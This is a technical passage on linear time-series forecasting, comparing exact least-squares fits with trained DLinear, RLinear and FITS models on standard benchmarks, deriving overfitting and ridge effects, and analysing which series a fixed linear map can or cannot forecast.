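This is ordinary least squares, or OLS. Adding a column of ones to X includes a constant. The restricted models have exact solutions too. Subtracting each window's mean from both the window and its target before the regression gives the solution for NLinear. RLinear also requires σ as an extra input.

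Toner and Darlow first checked whether gradient descent finds these solutions in practice. They trained RLinear, NLinear, and versions of DLinear and FITS with instance normalisation on ETTh1 for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), with a 720-step window and a 336-step horizon. The four tables of weights were nearly identical to each other and to the exact solution. In a longer run of 350 epochs, all four kept moving towards it at different speeds. The exception was FITS's constants, which stayed close to zero because the way FITS scales its Fourier transform makes them learn about L times more slowly than they otherwise would.

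They then compared test errors on eight of the nine standard datasets, leaving out ILI, again with a 720-step window. They used early stopping for the trained models, keeping the version from the epoch with the lowest validation error. The exact solutions had the lower error in 23 of the 32 combinations of dataset and horizon, or 72%. Here is a selection, where IN means instance normalisation.

| Dataset and horizon | OLS | Linear, trained | OLS with IN | RLinear, trained | FITS with IN, trained |
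|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1, 96 | 0.306 | 0.314 | 0.307 | 0.312 | 0.309 |
| Traffic, 96 | 0.385 | 0.386 | 0.385 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| ETTh1, 720 | 0.491 | 0.512 | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.428 |
| ETTh2, 720 | 0.900 | 0.619 | 0.380 | 0.384 | 0.377 |
| Exchange-Rate, 720 | 1.392 | 0.717 | 0.992 | 0.948 | 0.965 |

The 72% figure overstates the advantage of OLS. To three decimals, the better of the two OLS models had the lowest error in 17 combinations, tied for lowest in seven and had a higher error than the best model in eight. Each of the 17 wins was by less than 1%. Gradient descent evidently trains linear models well enough, and the small differences between DLinear, RLinear and FITS in published tables mostly reflect how long and how fast each one was trained. OLS's losses were larger than its wins. It lost at all four horizons on Exchange-Rate, and at 720 days the better OLS model's error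 was 38% higher than trained Linear's, although Linear's score there varied a lot between seeds.

OLS has, by construction, the lowest training error of any model of its form, so a poor training fit cannot explain its error of 0.900 on ETTh2. Linear stops early and fits the training data worse, but its forecast error is only 0.619. The cause must be overfitting or distribution shift. Instance normalisation brings the error down to 0.380, yet it removes only one degree of freedom from the 720 weights in each row and changes how the constant scales. If noise spread over all 720 weights were the main problem, so small a restriction would hardly help. Most of the excess error must come from how the model handles the level of the series, which points to shift.

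The result for FITS on ETTh1 is harder to classify. With instance normalisation (IN), FITS has the same formula as OLS with IN, but its error is 0.428 and that of OLS is 0.460. The two models differ mainly in their constants. Toner and Darlow attribute the gap to overfitting, since ETTh1 is small and FITS's constants are slow to adjust, which limits overfitting. The constants record the series' average movement over the following 720 hours during the training year. That year contains only 12 separate stretches of 720 hours, so the average is noisy, but it could equally well have been accurate for that year and wrong for the next.

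On the largest datasets, the exact solution did well without any protection against overfitting, and Toner and Darlow suggest that a linear model may be too simple for them. If so, better training won't get a linear forecaster with this window much below 0.385 on Traffic. PatchTST scored 0.345 in tests by Moretti and colleagues, with calendar features and a window less than half as long.

### How much a linear forecaster overfits

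Least squares has a convenient property: we can calculate roughly how much it overfits. Suppose that the true relation is linear, so that each target equals the right weighted sum plus an error with variance s². Write w for the true weights of one output and e for the column of training errors. The fitted weights are then

ŵ = w + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe

The second term is the noise that the model has fitted. For a new window x (with a 1 for the constant), it adds s² · xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x to the expected squared error. With n independent training windows, XᵀX is about n times the average of xxᵀ, so the two nearly cancel when we average over new windows from the same source. What remains is

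extra error ≈ s² · p / n

where p is the number of parameters for that output. Each parameter adds s²/n, whatever its input measures. On the training windows, the error is *below* s² by the same amount.

The training data of ETTh1 cover twelve 30-day months, or 8,640 hours. At a 96-step horizon, one channel gives these figures.

| Window | Parameters per output | Training examples | Extra error |
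|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 97 | 8,449 | 1.1% |
| 336 | 337 | 8,209 | 4.1% |
| 720 | 721 | 7,825 | 9.2% |

A linear forecaster does overfit, and a longer window helps only if the added history reduces the unavoidable error by more than the extra error from overfitting. Overfitting is worse on the weekly ILI data, which have about 676 training weeks, so a two-year window and a 24-week horizon leave 549 examples for 105 parameters. The extra error there is 19%.

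Published scores fit this picture. When the window grew from the 336 steps used in 2022 to Toner and Darlow's 720, the unrestricted linear model's error at a 96-step horizon fell from 0.410 to 0.385 on Traffic and from 0.176 to 0.142 on Weather. The error barely changed on the small ETTh1 (0.375 and 0.376) and rose on ETTh2 and Exchange-Rate. The comparison is rough because the researchers also fitted the models differently.

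Sharing weights between channels reduces the extra error, because every channel supplies examples. If the seven channels of ETTh1 were independent and followed the same rule, the extra error would fall from 4.1% to 0.6%. This helps explain why, in the previous section, giving each Traffic channel its own weights raised the linear model's error by 4%, from 0.410 to 0.426. The formula predicts an increase of 2.8% for a 336-step window and about 11,850 examples per channel. On Weather, which has three times as many time steps, separate weights should raise the error by only 0.9%, and the benefit of fitting each instrument separately was far larger than that.

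All these percentages assume independent examples, but real training windows overlap. The problem is the overlap between forecast periods, not between inputs. When the model forecasts one step ahead and the window contains everything relevant, each new example has a new, independent error, and the formula still holds approximately. But the error in a forecast 96 hours ahead reflects everything unforeseen in those 96 hours, and the next example shares 95 of them. If each hour contributes an equal, independent shock, errors k hours apart have a correlation of 1 − k/96. Together, these correlations make the variance of the average error about 96 times what it would be if the errors were independent. For estimating the constant, 8,209 overlapping examples are therefore worth only about 86 independent ones.

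The same applies to the model's response to the level of the window, if that level drifts slowly. These two quantities then add about 1.2% each instead of 0.01%, and the total for the 336-step window rises from about 4% to over 6%. Patterns that change from hour to hour are affected much less, because the shared errors largely cancel. A linear model is therefore most prone to fitting noise in its response to the level, which is also where it's most vulnerable to distribution shift. NLinear and RLinear avoid fitting that response by forcing the weights to sum to one.

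### What a ridge penalty does

The formula is also optimistic because of how least squares handles strongly correlated inputs. Suppose two neighbouring values in the window each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Their sum varies a lot, so least squares estimates its effect precisely. Their difference hardly varies, so the estimate of its effect has about 200 times as much variance. Least squares might give one value a weight of 8 and the other −7 where 0.5 and 0.5 would do almost as well. This adds little error on new data from the same source, where the two values stay close together. If they move apart in the test period, the large opposite weights magnify the gap.

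Ridge regression adds a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights, and it too has an exact solution:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty multiplies the estimated effect of each independent pattern in the inputs by d/(d + λ), where d measures how much that pattern varies in the training data. In the example, with the sum and difference both scaled to unit length, d is 1.99n for the sum and 0.01n for the difference. With λ = 0.01n, ridge shrinks the estimated effect of the sum by 0.5% and that of the difference by half. Halving the estimate cuts its variance to a quarter but adds bias, because any real effect of the difference is halved too.

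Simulations in *Adaptive Norm-Based Regularization for Neural Networks* (2026) are consistent with this reasoning. Ridge tended to do better where predictors were highly correlated or many of them mattered, and Lasso did better where only a few mattered. A window of hourly data usually resembles the cases where Ridge did better.

Adding useless inputs to a linear model can also shrink its coefficients. In *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization*, Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023) study linear models with more predictors than observations, where a few hidden factors drive the data. They prove that, in large samples, adding predictors made of pure noise can make forecasts as accurate as those of a model given the true factors. The many noise predictors act much like a ridge penalty. Removing them all can make forecasts worse when the number of remaining predictors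 is close to the number of observations, where least squares is most unstable. In their tests on US inflation, international GDP growth and the US equity premium, the added noise made forecasts more accurate and more stable. The number of parameters is therefore a reliable guide to overfitting only when it is much smaller than the number of examples.

However, ridge barely shrinks a model's response to the level of the window, because the level varies more than almost anything else in the window and so its d is large. A model that handles the level badly, as plain OLS does on ETTh2, needs normalisation rather than shrinkage.

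### Tuned ridge regression

Most papers fit their linear baselines with one window length and no penalty. *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?* (Huang, Xu and Darlow, 2026) instead used ridge regression and tuned the window length, the normalisation, the strength of the penalty, and augmentation (adding altered copies of the training data). The tuned models beat earlier linear forecasters in most combinations of dataset and horizon, and beat Transformer, MLP and convolutional baselines on six of eight standard datasets.

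Huang and colleagues often found that the best input window did not lengthen steadily as the forecast horizon grew. They fitted a power law relating the best window to the horizon. On ETTm2 the exponent was 0.46, so going from 96 to 720 steps ahead makes the best window about 2.5 times as long. On Exchange-Rate and Traffic it was −0.19, so the same change makes the best window about a third shorter. This is plausible under the variance calculation, because distant values add as much noise at every horizon but may improve the forecast less at long horizons.

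In nearly every case, the search chose to normalise by only the most recent part of the window. This is a compromise between RLinear, which uses the mean of the whole window, and NLinear, which uses only the last value. Series within the same dataset often needed different settings, and the best setup ranged from one model shared by all series to a separate model for each.

The benchmark site Wizwand lists one score per dataset for Huang and colleagues' tuned models. It gives no horizon, but the scores are about the size one would expect at 96 steps. If that is the horizon, the tuned models improve on Toner and Darlow's OLS with instance normalisation by 3% on ETTm1 (0.297 against 0.307), by under 2% on Traffic (0.379 against 0.385) and not at all on Weather (0.141 for both). The largest gain is 6% on Exchange-Rate, where the tuned model scores 0.081, the same as repeating the last value.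 A linear forecaster can achieve most of its possible accuracy on these datasets with a long window, a sensible treatment of the level and an exact fit.

The six wins also depend on how thoroughly the baselines were tuned. When Brigato and colleagues tuned DLinear and four networks with the same kind of search, DLinear did slightly worse on average. But tuning also helps linear models beyond the eight datasets. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reports that a carefully tuned linear regression beat both iTransformer and Chronos Base, a large pretrained forecaster, on GIFT-Eval, a collection built for testing such forecasters. It recommends adding more nonlinear data to such benchmarks, because a test on which linear regression does this well cannot show much about what larger models add.

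### vLinear

Some recent models are called linear in a looser sense. *vLinear* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from networks such as iTransformer, which use attention to compare channels. For the 321 customers in Electricity, attention computes 321 × 321 = 103,041 new weights for every window. vLinear instead learns 321 positive weights that sum to one and stay fixed after training, and uses them to give every channel the same weighted average of all the channels. Replacing attention with this component in existing Transformers improved their accuracy and made them up to five times faster.

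vLinear mixes channels linearly, but the model as a whole is nonlinear. It applies instance normalisation to the window, then passes the data through blocks that each contain a two-layer MLP and further normalisation. The normalisation steps divide by a spread computed from the data, and the MLPs handle the patterns over time. vLinear also trains on a different objective, which measures absolute instead of squared errors and gives near-term steps more weight. A good score for vLinear is therefore evidence that mixing channels doesn't require data-dependent weights, but it doesn't show that a linear forecaster is enough.

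Yue and colleagues report that vLinear gets the best results on 22 benchmarks, with DLinear far behind on several. On Electricity, averaged over the four usual horizons, vLinear's error is 0.153 and DLinear's is 0.212. But a DLinear error that high is typical of a 96-step input window. The next table compares vLinear's averages with those of Toner and Darlow's OLS, which uses instance normalisation and a 720-step input window.

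| Dataset | OLS with IN, 720 steps | vLinear |
|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 0.356 | 0.369 |
| ETTm2 | 0.249 | 0.268 |
| ETTh1 | 0.423 | 0.416 |
| ETTh2 | 0.334 | 0.358 |
| Electricity | 0.162 | 0.153 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| Weather | 0.217 | 0.233 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.400 | 0.341 |

Least squares has a lower error than vLinear on five of the eight datasets. The DLinear scores suggest that vLinear was given only 96 steps of history. If so, the comparison favours least squares, and vLinear might well win with a longer history. On Exchange-Rate, the long window works against least squares, because at a 720-day horizon it leaves about 3,900 overlapping examples per currency to fit 721 parameters. DLinear, which apparently used a shorter window, scores 0.354 on that dataset.

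## Which series a fixed linear map can and cannot forecast

Linear forecasters do well on certain benchmark datasets, but the results don't show which property of the data makes this possible. Mathematics gives part of the answer. A single table of weights can forecast some kinds of series perfectly at every horizon, but for others no table of weights does better than forecasting the mean, even though each value exactly determines the next.

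### Repeating patterns

The simplest case is a series that repeats every P steps. If the window covers at least one period, a linear forecaster can copy the value from the same point in the latest cycle. For example, if the data are hourly with a daily cycle and x(L) is the last value in the window, the forecast six hours ahead puts a weight of 1 on x(L − 18) and zero on every other value. The forecast 30 hours ahead uses the same value. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the whole table of weights. It depends only on P, so the same weights work for a cycle of any shape.

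Many other tables work equally well. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the forecaster can copy any earlier cycle, or mix several, as long as the weights sum to one. Mixing is better when the data are noisy. If each value contains independent noise with variance s², copying one cycle adds variance s² to the forecast, while averaging the 14 daily cycles in a 336-hour window adds only s²/14. In the paper's plot of the weights that a linear layer learned on ETTh1, the pattern repeats every 24 steps.

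Both papers extend the result to cycles that grow or shrink, where x(t) = a · x(t − P) + c. Their formulas are correct only within the first period of the forecast. At step i, the correct weight is aᵐ and the correct constant is c(1 + a + … + aᵐ⁻¹), where m is i/P rounded up. With a = 1.1 and P = 24, the correct weight for a forecast 30 hours ahead is 1.21, but the published formulas give 1.1. A fixed linear map can still forecast these series, because the corrected weights are also fixed.

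### A trend on top of the cycle

Real series also drift. Chen and colleagues therefore consider a series x(t) = g(t) + f(t), where g repeats every P steps and f changes by at most K per step (mathematicians call such an f K-Lipschitz). They prove that if the window has at least P + 1 values, there is a linear forecaster whose error at step i is at most

K(i + min(i, P))

The proof constructs a linear map that copies the value at the matching point of the cycle and adds the last value minus the value one period earlier. The periodic parts cancel, so the error is the difference between two changes in the non-periodic part, f. The first is the change over the i steps of the forecast, which is at most K · i. The second is the change over part of one period inside the window, which is at most K · min(i, P).

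Suppose the period is 24 and f is a straight line that rises by K at every step. The constructed forecaster is exact for the first 23 steps. At step 24 its error is 24K, and at step 96 it is 96K, against a bound of 120K. The reason is that it never adds more than one period's rise, while the series has risen for four periods by step 96. The remedy is to add that rise m times:

ŷᵢ = x(L + i − mP) + m · (x(L) − x(L − P))

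This map forecasts a periodic series with a linear trend exactly, and its weights still depend only on position. But it amplifies noise. At step 96 the forecast is 5x(L) − 4x(L − 24), which multiplies the noise variance by 5² + 4² = 41.

| Step | Bound | Error of Chen and colleagues' forecaster on a straight trend | Its noise variance | Noise variance of the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24K | 0 | 3s² | 3s² |
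| 24 | 48K | 24K | s² | 5s² |
| 36 | 60K | 24K | 3s² | 9s² |
| 96 | 120K | 96K | s² | 41s² |

The exact rule also does worse if the trend reverses. When a rising line starts to fall at the end of the window, the rule's error at step 96 is 192K, twice that of the other forecaster. A longer window fixes the noise problem but not the error from a reversal. With two weeks of hourly data, the forecaster can estimate the slope from the difference between the two weekly averages. At step 96 the resulting rule is still exact on a straight trend and a daily cycle, and it multiplies the noise variance by only 1.01.

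The bound is loose at long horizons. On a standardised series with a period of 24 and K = 0.01 per hour, it allows an error of 1.2 standard deviations at step 96 and 7.44 at step 720. Even the error at step 96 gives a squared error of 1.44, while always forecasting the mean gives a mean squared error of about 1. Li and colleagues prove a similar bound, K(P + i), by copying alone, without the trend correction. The two bounds are equal from step P onwards, but one step ahead with a period of 24, Li and colleagues' bound is 25K and Chen and colleagues' is 2K.

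Both theorems prove that a good linear map exists, but not that training will find it. Chen and colleagues also note that their analysis does not cover highly volatile series, which are neither periodic nor smooth.

### Linear recurrences

Cycles and straight trends belong to a much larger family. A series follows a linear recurrence of order r if every value is the same weighted sum of the r values before it:

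x(n) = a₁x(n − 1) + a₂x(n − 2) + … + aᵣx(n − r)

*Basic Singular Spectrum Analysis and Forecasting with R* (Golyandina and Korobeynikov, 2012) describes the series that satisfy a linear recurrence as sums of products of polynomials, exponentials and sinusoids. To find the series that satisfy a given recurrence, we replace x(n) with μⁿ and solve for μ. Each root μ contributes an exponential, a pair of complex roots contributes a sinusoid, and a repeated root contributes a polynomial factor.

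| Series | Roots | Forecast of the next value |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential μⁿ | μ | μ · x(L) |
| Straight line | 1, twice | 2x(L) − x(L − 1) |
| Sinusoid that advances by an angle ω per step | cos ω ± i sin ω | 2cos(ω) · x(L) − x(L − 1) |
| Any pattern with period P | P roots, evenly spaced on the unit circle | x(L + 1 − P) |
| Periodic pattern plus a straight line | The same P roots, with 1 twice | x(L) + x(L + 1 − P) − x(L − P) |

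Forecasting a sum of such series requires the roots of all its parts. For example, forecasting the sum of a daily cycle in hourly data, a straight trend and a decaying exponential takes 24 + 1 + 1 = 26 past values.

The same 26 values are enough for every horizon. The forecast for step 2 is a weighted sum of past values and the forecast for step 1, which is itself a weighted sum of past values, and later steps follow in the same way. A linear forecaster with a long enough window can therefore be exact at all T steps. But training does not force the row for step 2 to equal the row for step 1 applied twice. For this reason, *Time Series Forecasting Through the Lens of Dynamics* (2025) treats the models of Zeng and colleagues as relaxed versions of linear dynamical systems.

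*Characteristic Root Analysis and Regularization for Linear Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a linear model can represent a series if the model's characteristic roots include all of the series' roots. Instance normalisation guarantees that the model has a root of 1, which lets a constant level pass through unchanged. This is equivalent to the previous section's condition that each row of weights sums to one.

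Extra roots do no harm in a noiseless series, but noise gives the fitted model roots that don't belong to the series. Golyandina and Korobeynikov warn that such roots can make forecasts unstable if their size is above 1. In an iterated forecast, a spurious root of 1.02 makes an error grow almost sevenfold over 96 steps. Direct forecasting avoids this compounding, but each row of the linear map still fits some noise. Wang and colleagues prove that, for pure noise, the spurious weights shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the series length, so halving them takes four times as much data.

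Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first limits the rank of the table of weights, so that all T forecasts depend on a few combinations of the past values. The second, Root Purge, is a penalty that trains the model to respond less to noise. With shared weights and a 96-step horizon, Root Purge lowered the error from 0.375 to 0.359 on ETTh1 and left it at 0.162 on ETTm2, which has four times as many time steps. In their main comparison, they chose the penalty's strength by its test score, so the gain on ETTh1 is somewhat overstated.

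### Instance normalisation and trends

Li and colleagues trained a single linear layer on a simulated sine wave, a straight line, and the sum of the two. The layer fitted the sine wave well and the line badly, with or without a constant term. They conclude that linear models cannot capture unbounded trends.

That conclusion is too strong, because the rule 2x(L) − x(L − 1) forecasts any straight line exactly, and least squares finds an exact rule from noise-free windows of a line. The poor fit must therefore be a training failure. Li and colleagues suggest a cause in an appendix. A natural solution for a rising line is to copy the last value and add a large constant, but gradient descent updates the weights and the constant from the same error signal, so it cannot easily enlarge the constant without also changing the weights.

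With RevIN, the same layer forecast the line accurately. Normalisation makes all rising straight lines identical, so the model always receives the same input and target and needs to learn only one constant for each future step. When RevIN reverses the normalisation, it multiplies that constant by the window's standard deviation, which is proportional to the line's slope.

This works less well when the daily cycle is much larger than the trend. The standard deviation then mainly reflects the size of the cycle, and the model's weights must capture the trend.

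### Channels that share one map

A model that shares weights between channels needs a single set that suits them all. Li and colleagues simulated three channels with different periods. RLinear could not fit them with shared weights, but it could with separate weights for each channel. A small MLP with shared weights could also fit them. In further simulations, the shared linear map did well with two channels but gradually worse as the researchers added channels with other periods. A longer window reduced the problem.

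A linear map shared across periodic channels can provably forecast every channel exactly if the input window is at least as long as the least common multiple of their periods, because after that many steps all the channels repeat together. For periods of 7 and 24 steps, the window must be at least 168 steps long to meet this condition.

The theorem gives a sufficient length, not the shortest one. A pattern with period 7 has seven roots and a pattern with period 24 has 24. They have only the root 1 in common, so a recurrence of order 7 + 24 − 1 = 30 covers both. It adds up seven old values and subtracts the six latest:

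x(L + 1) = [x(L − 23) + … + x(L − 29)] − [x(L) + … + x(L − 5)]

This works because, in both channels, the sum of the next value and the six before it equals the same sum 24 steps earlier. In a channel with period 24, every value repeats after 24 steps. In a channel with period 7, any seven consecutive values have the same sum. Solving the equality for the next value gives the rule.

But the short rule has 13 weights of 1 or −1, so it multiplies the noise variance by 13 when forecasting one step ahead. Copying the value from 168 steps earlier multiplies it by 1. The best forecast from a 168-step window adds the average of the seven values at the target's point in the 24-step cycle to the average of the 24 values at its point in the 7-step cycle, then subtracts the average of the whole window.

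| Window | Rule | Noise variance of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | Recurrence | 13s² |
| 168 steps | Copy one value | s² |
| 168 steps | Combine the three averages | 0.18s² |

A longer window therefore helps mostly by reducing noise. In some of Li and colleagues' simulations, a good shared map probably existed but training did not reach it. The channels in those simulations were sine waves. Each wave needs only two roots, so 20 past values are enough for ten waves, and RLinear's root at 1 requires one more. Li and colleagues suspect that a long, sparse table of weights is hard to optimise. Sparsity cannot trap gradient descent in a false minimum, but progress is very slow for patterns that hardly vary in the training data, and slow sine waves of similar frequency look almost the same within one window.

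On real data, separate maps helped Li and colleagues most on Weather. These are their squared errors with a 336-step window.

| Dataset and horizon | RLinear, shared weights | RLinear, own weights for each channel | Small MLP with RevIN, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, 96 | 0.175 | 0.146 | 0.149 |
| Weather, 720 | 0.329 | 0.314 | 0.316 |
| Electricity, 96 | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| Electricity, 720 | 0.209 | 0.202 | 0.203 |

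Li and colleagues attribute the gain to differences in period. This explanation is doubtful for the Weather dataset, whose measurements all follow the same daily cycle. They probably differ more in how long a disturbance lasts, since air pressure changes slowly and wind speed quickly. The channels share the roots that produce the daily cycle but differ in those that produce decaying exponentials, so a shared map must compromise between them.

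The shared MLP does about as well as the separate linear maps. Li and colleagues cite research showing that such a network is linear within each of many regions of the input space. It can therefore apply different weights to windows that look like pressure and windows that look like wind, even without attention or gates.

When Wang and colleagues fitted a separate map for each channel on the four ETT datasets, the error rose in 15 of the 16 combinations of dataset and horizon. The exception was at one horizon on the larger ETTm1, where it fell from 0.306 to 0.297. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, the error rose 6%, from 0.375 to 0.397, which is about what the variance formula in the previous section implies. With the 720-step window they used in their main comparison, the formula gives an extra error of 9.2% for one channel alone and about 1.3% for seven channels that follow the same rule, a difference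 of nearly 8%.

When Wang and colleagues added Root Purge to both versions, separate maps won seven of the 16 comparisons, tied three and lost six. This suggests that the ETT channels do differ, but that the benefit of fitting each one separately is about as large as the cost in fitted noise. (The labels in this literature are confusing: Li and colleagues call separate maps "channel-independent", while Wang and colleagues use that term for a shared map.)

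### Random series

So far, the underlying series has been deterministic, with noise only in the measurements. In many real series the process itself is random, so each value brings something new that later values then inherit. Suppose the series is stationary, which means that its average, its variance and its autocorrelations don't change over time. Write r(k) for the autocorrelation at a distance of k steps. The best fixed weights w for step i satisfy one equation for each position j in the window:

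Σₖ wₖ · r(j − k) = r(L + i − j)

The left side describes how the past values relate to one another, and the right side describes how each of them relates to the target. This classical result is known as Wiener–Hopf theory. The equations involve only the autocorrelations at distances from 1 to L + T − 1. With L = 336 and T = 96, those 431 numbers determine all 32,256 weights. *From HL to H+L-1 Parameters* (2026) uses this structure to build a forecaster with only L + T − 1 coefficients. An ordinary linear forecaster instead estimates every weight separately, which can make the estimates noisier.

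These are the best *linear* forecasts. If the series is also Gaussian, meaning that any set of its values has a joint normal distribution, they are the best forecasts of any kind in squared error. The error of the best linear forecast is uncorrelated with every value in the window, because otherwise changing the weights would improve the forecast. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the window contains no information about the error, and no nonlinear function of the window can reduce it.

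In a series where each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus independent Gaussian noise, the best forecast 20 steps ahead is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 times the last value. This forecast explains only 1.5% of the variance, and no network, however large, can improve on it.

A linear map can be enough even when a series isn't exactly normal. *Least Squares for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives two conditions under which it is. The window must contain everything in the past that matters for the future, and the average future value must be a linear function of the window. For such a series, a network that computes its weights from the data can at best match the right fixed weights, and it makes avoidable errors wherever its forecasts differ from theirs.

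### A series that looks like noise

Outside the Gaussian case, an error can be uncorrelated with the past and still depend on it. The logistic map is an extreme example. Each value follows from the previous one with no randomness at all:

x(t + 1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t))

Starting from 0.2, the series continues 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82. It is chaotic and looks random. In the lecture notes *Time Series II*, Wingreen (2011) observes that it has the same autocorrelation function as measurement noise.

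The calculation is simple with the exact solution of the map, x(t) = sin²(2ᵗξ), where the angle ξ depends on the starting value. A trigonometric identity turns this into

x(t) = ½ − ½cos(2ᵗ⁺¹ξ)

The series has mean ½ and variance 1/8. Its deviations from the mean at two different times are proportional to cosines of different whole-number multiples of the same angle, and the product of two such cosines averages to zero. The autocorrelation is therefore zero at every nonzero lag, as *The Emergence of the Normal Distribution in Deterministic Chaotic Maps* (2024) also derives.

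Because r(k) is zero for every k ≥ 1, the right side of the equations for the best weights is zero, and so are the weights. The best linear forecaster therefore predicts the mean, whatever the window and the horizon, and scores 1 on the standardised scale. One step ahead, for example, 0.2 and 0.8 both lead to 0.64, while 0.5 leads to 1. The next value rises with the current one in the lower half of the range and falls in the upper half, so the best straight line through the points is flat.

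Yet a slightly more flexible model can forecast the series. If we add the square of the last value as an extra input, a linear regression finds the exact rule 4x − 4x². A small neural network could approximate the same curve.

This advantage disappears at long horizons. The angle doubles at every step, and so does any error in it. The error grows about a millionfold in 20 steps, so by then a forecast from a value measured to six decimal places is useless. At a horizon of 96 steps, even someone who knows the exact rule can do little better than forecast the mean. A benchmark with long horizons could therefore hide a large difference between linear and nonlinear models at short ones. How well linear forecasters do on measurements from real chaotic systems has to be tested separately.

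### A sinusoid of unknown frequency

Linear forecasters can also fail on a collection of series that are all individually linear. A sinusoid follows the rule

x(L + 1) = 2cos(ω) · x(L) − x(L − 1)

For one sinusoid with a steady frequency, 2cos(ω) is a constant that training can find. But if one model must forecast many sinusoids with different frequencies, or if the frequency changes after training, the right coefficient differs between windows, and the model has to infer it from each window's values.

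Three values are enough, because the same rule applied one step earlier gives

2cos(ω) = (x(L) + x(L − 2)) / x(L − 1)

The window (0, 1, 1) gives a coefficient of 1 and a forecast of 0, while (−1, 1, 1) gives a coefficient of 0 and a forecast of −1. This forecaster computes a weight from each window and applies it to that same window, which no fixed linear map can do. When the series is noisy, the division is unreliable if x(L − 1) is close to zero, so in practice a forecaster would estimate the coefficient from a longer window.

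A fixed map can forecast sinusoids with a limited number of known frequencies, using two past values for each frequency, but not sinusoids whose frequencies span a continuous range. If the sinusoids have random phases and ω is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and π, the average of cos(kω) is zero for every whole number k ≥ 1. The autocorrelation across the collection is then zero at every lag k, so the best shared linear map forecasts the mean however long the window is, as it does for the logistic map.

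Random series have the same problem, as Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, show. They consider processes in which each value is a weighted sum of the previous two plus Gaussian noise, with different weights in each process. For any one process, the best forecast is linear and needs two past values. For a model that does not know which process it faces, the best forecast is an average over all the possible processes, each weighted by how probable it is given the window. With two possible processes, this is

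ŷ = π · (forecast of process 1) + (1 − π) · (forecast of process 2)

The probability π depends on the values in the window, so the best weights on the past values do too. Two past values are no longer enough, because a longer window makes identifying the process more reliable. This is another reason long windows help models that share weights between channels, besides averaging out noise and covering long cycles.

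Butera and colleagues tested this with least squares, so a failure of gradient descent cannot explain the results. They generated 10,000 observations from each process and fitted the maps to the first 80%. A separate linear map for each series came close to the lowest possible error with a two-step window, but a single map shared by all the series was still clearly worse with a 300-step window.

They then refitted the separate maps using only 300 observations of each series, as many as the shared map received in its longest window. The separate maps still came close to the lowest possible error. So 300 values contain enough information to identify the process, but fixed weights cannot use it. In a related experiment on 1,000 mildly nonlinear series, a shared recurrent network approached the lowest possible error, though it needed a window much longer than two steps.

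## The argument that data-dependent weights invite overfitting

To forecast some series, such as a sinusoid of unknown frequency, a model must compute its weights from the window. Chen and colleagues argue that computing weights from the data does harm on more regular series. A linear forecaster's weights depend only on position, which is what matters when a pattern repeats. Recurrent and attention networks can in principle also learn such weights, but Chen and colleagues think this is difficult for them: "They usually overfit on the data instead of solely considering the positions." They add that this may help explain the 2022 results.

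The argument contains three claims, and each could be true without the others:

- Fixed weights are enough for the series in question.
- Networks with data-dependent weights struggle to learn weights that depend on position alone.
- The errors that result are overfitting, and not some other kind of failure.

Chen and colleagues support the claim that fixed weights are enough with a theorem on periodic and smooth series, but they do not test the other two claims in isolation. Such a test would require training two networks that differ only in how they obtain their weights, then comparing each network's error on training windows with its error on new windows from the same period. Without it, overfitting is not the only possible explanation, and Ilbert and colleagues attribute a similar failure to optimisation. *Curse of Attention* (Ke, Liang and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless treats the argument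 as a finding, citing the TSMixer paper for the statement that Transformers overfit time series because their attention depends on the data.

*Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026), a neural-network estimate of trend inflation, argues that attention can overfit macroeconomic series because they offer so few observations per parameter. It keeps the data-dependent weights but computes them with very few parameters. Each past month's weight depends on how closely its economic indicators resemble the current ones and on how recent it is. If this works, the risk of overfitting comes from the size of the usual attention layer rather than from data-dependence itself.

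### Copying a value with attention

We can check by construction how hard it is for attention to imitate fixed weights. Take an hourly series with a daily cycle and a 48-hour window. To forecast six hours ahead, the network should copy the value from 18 hours before the end of the window. Suppose the attention scores depend only on the position codes, and the score of the right step exceeds the other 47 scores by s. The softmax then gives that step a weight of

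eˢ / (eˢ + 47)

For a weight of 99%, eˢ must equal 99 × 47 = 4,653, so s must be about 8.4. This lead grows slowly with window length.

| Weight on the right step | Lead needed, 48 steps | Lead needed, 336 steps | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 | 5.8 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 8.4 | 10.4 | 0.0001 |

The last column assumes that the copied value has variance 1 and that the other steps average about zero. An added error of 0.01 is about as large as the gap between PatchTST and the best linear model on Electricity, so a network needs a weight somewhat above 90% to be competitive.

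Attention can therefore copy by position without extreme parameters. If the query and the key each have 64 entries of size 1.03 with matching signs, their score is 64 × 1.03² / √64, or about 8.5. But training has to produce the lead of 8.4 over the other scores. Random queries and keys of ordinary size give scores with a standard deviation of about 1, so a lead that large will not arise by chance.

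The softmax also slows training. When a step has weight p, a small change in its score changes the weight by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.02 at the start, when all 48 steps have equal weight, rises to 0.25 at a weight of 50%, and falls to 0.01 at 99%. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that dividing the scores by the square root of the key's length prevents the softmax from putting almost all the weight on one key, which would make the weights hard to adjust. But a network that copies has to put almost all the weight on one key. In a linear layer, a weight is as easy to adjust at 0.99 as at 0.5.

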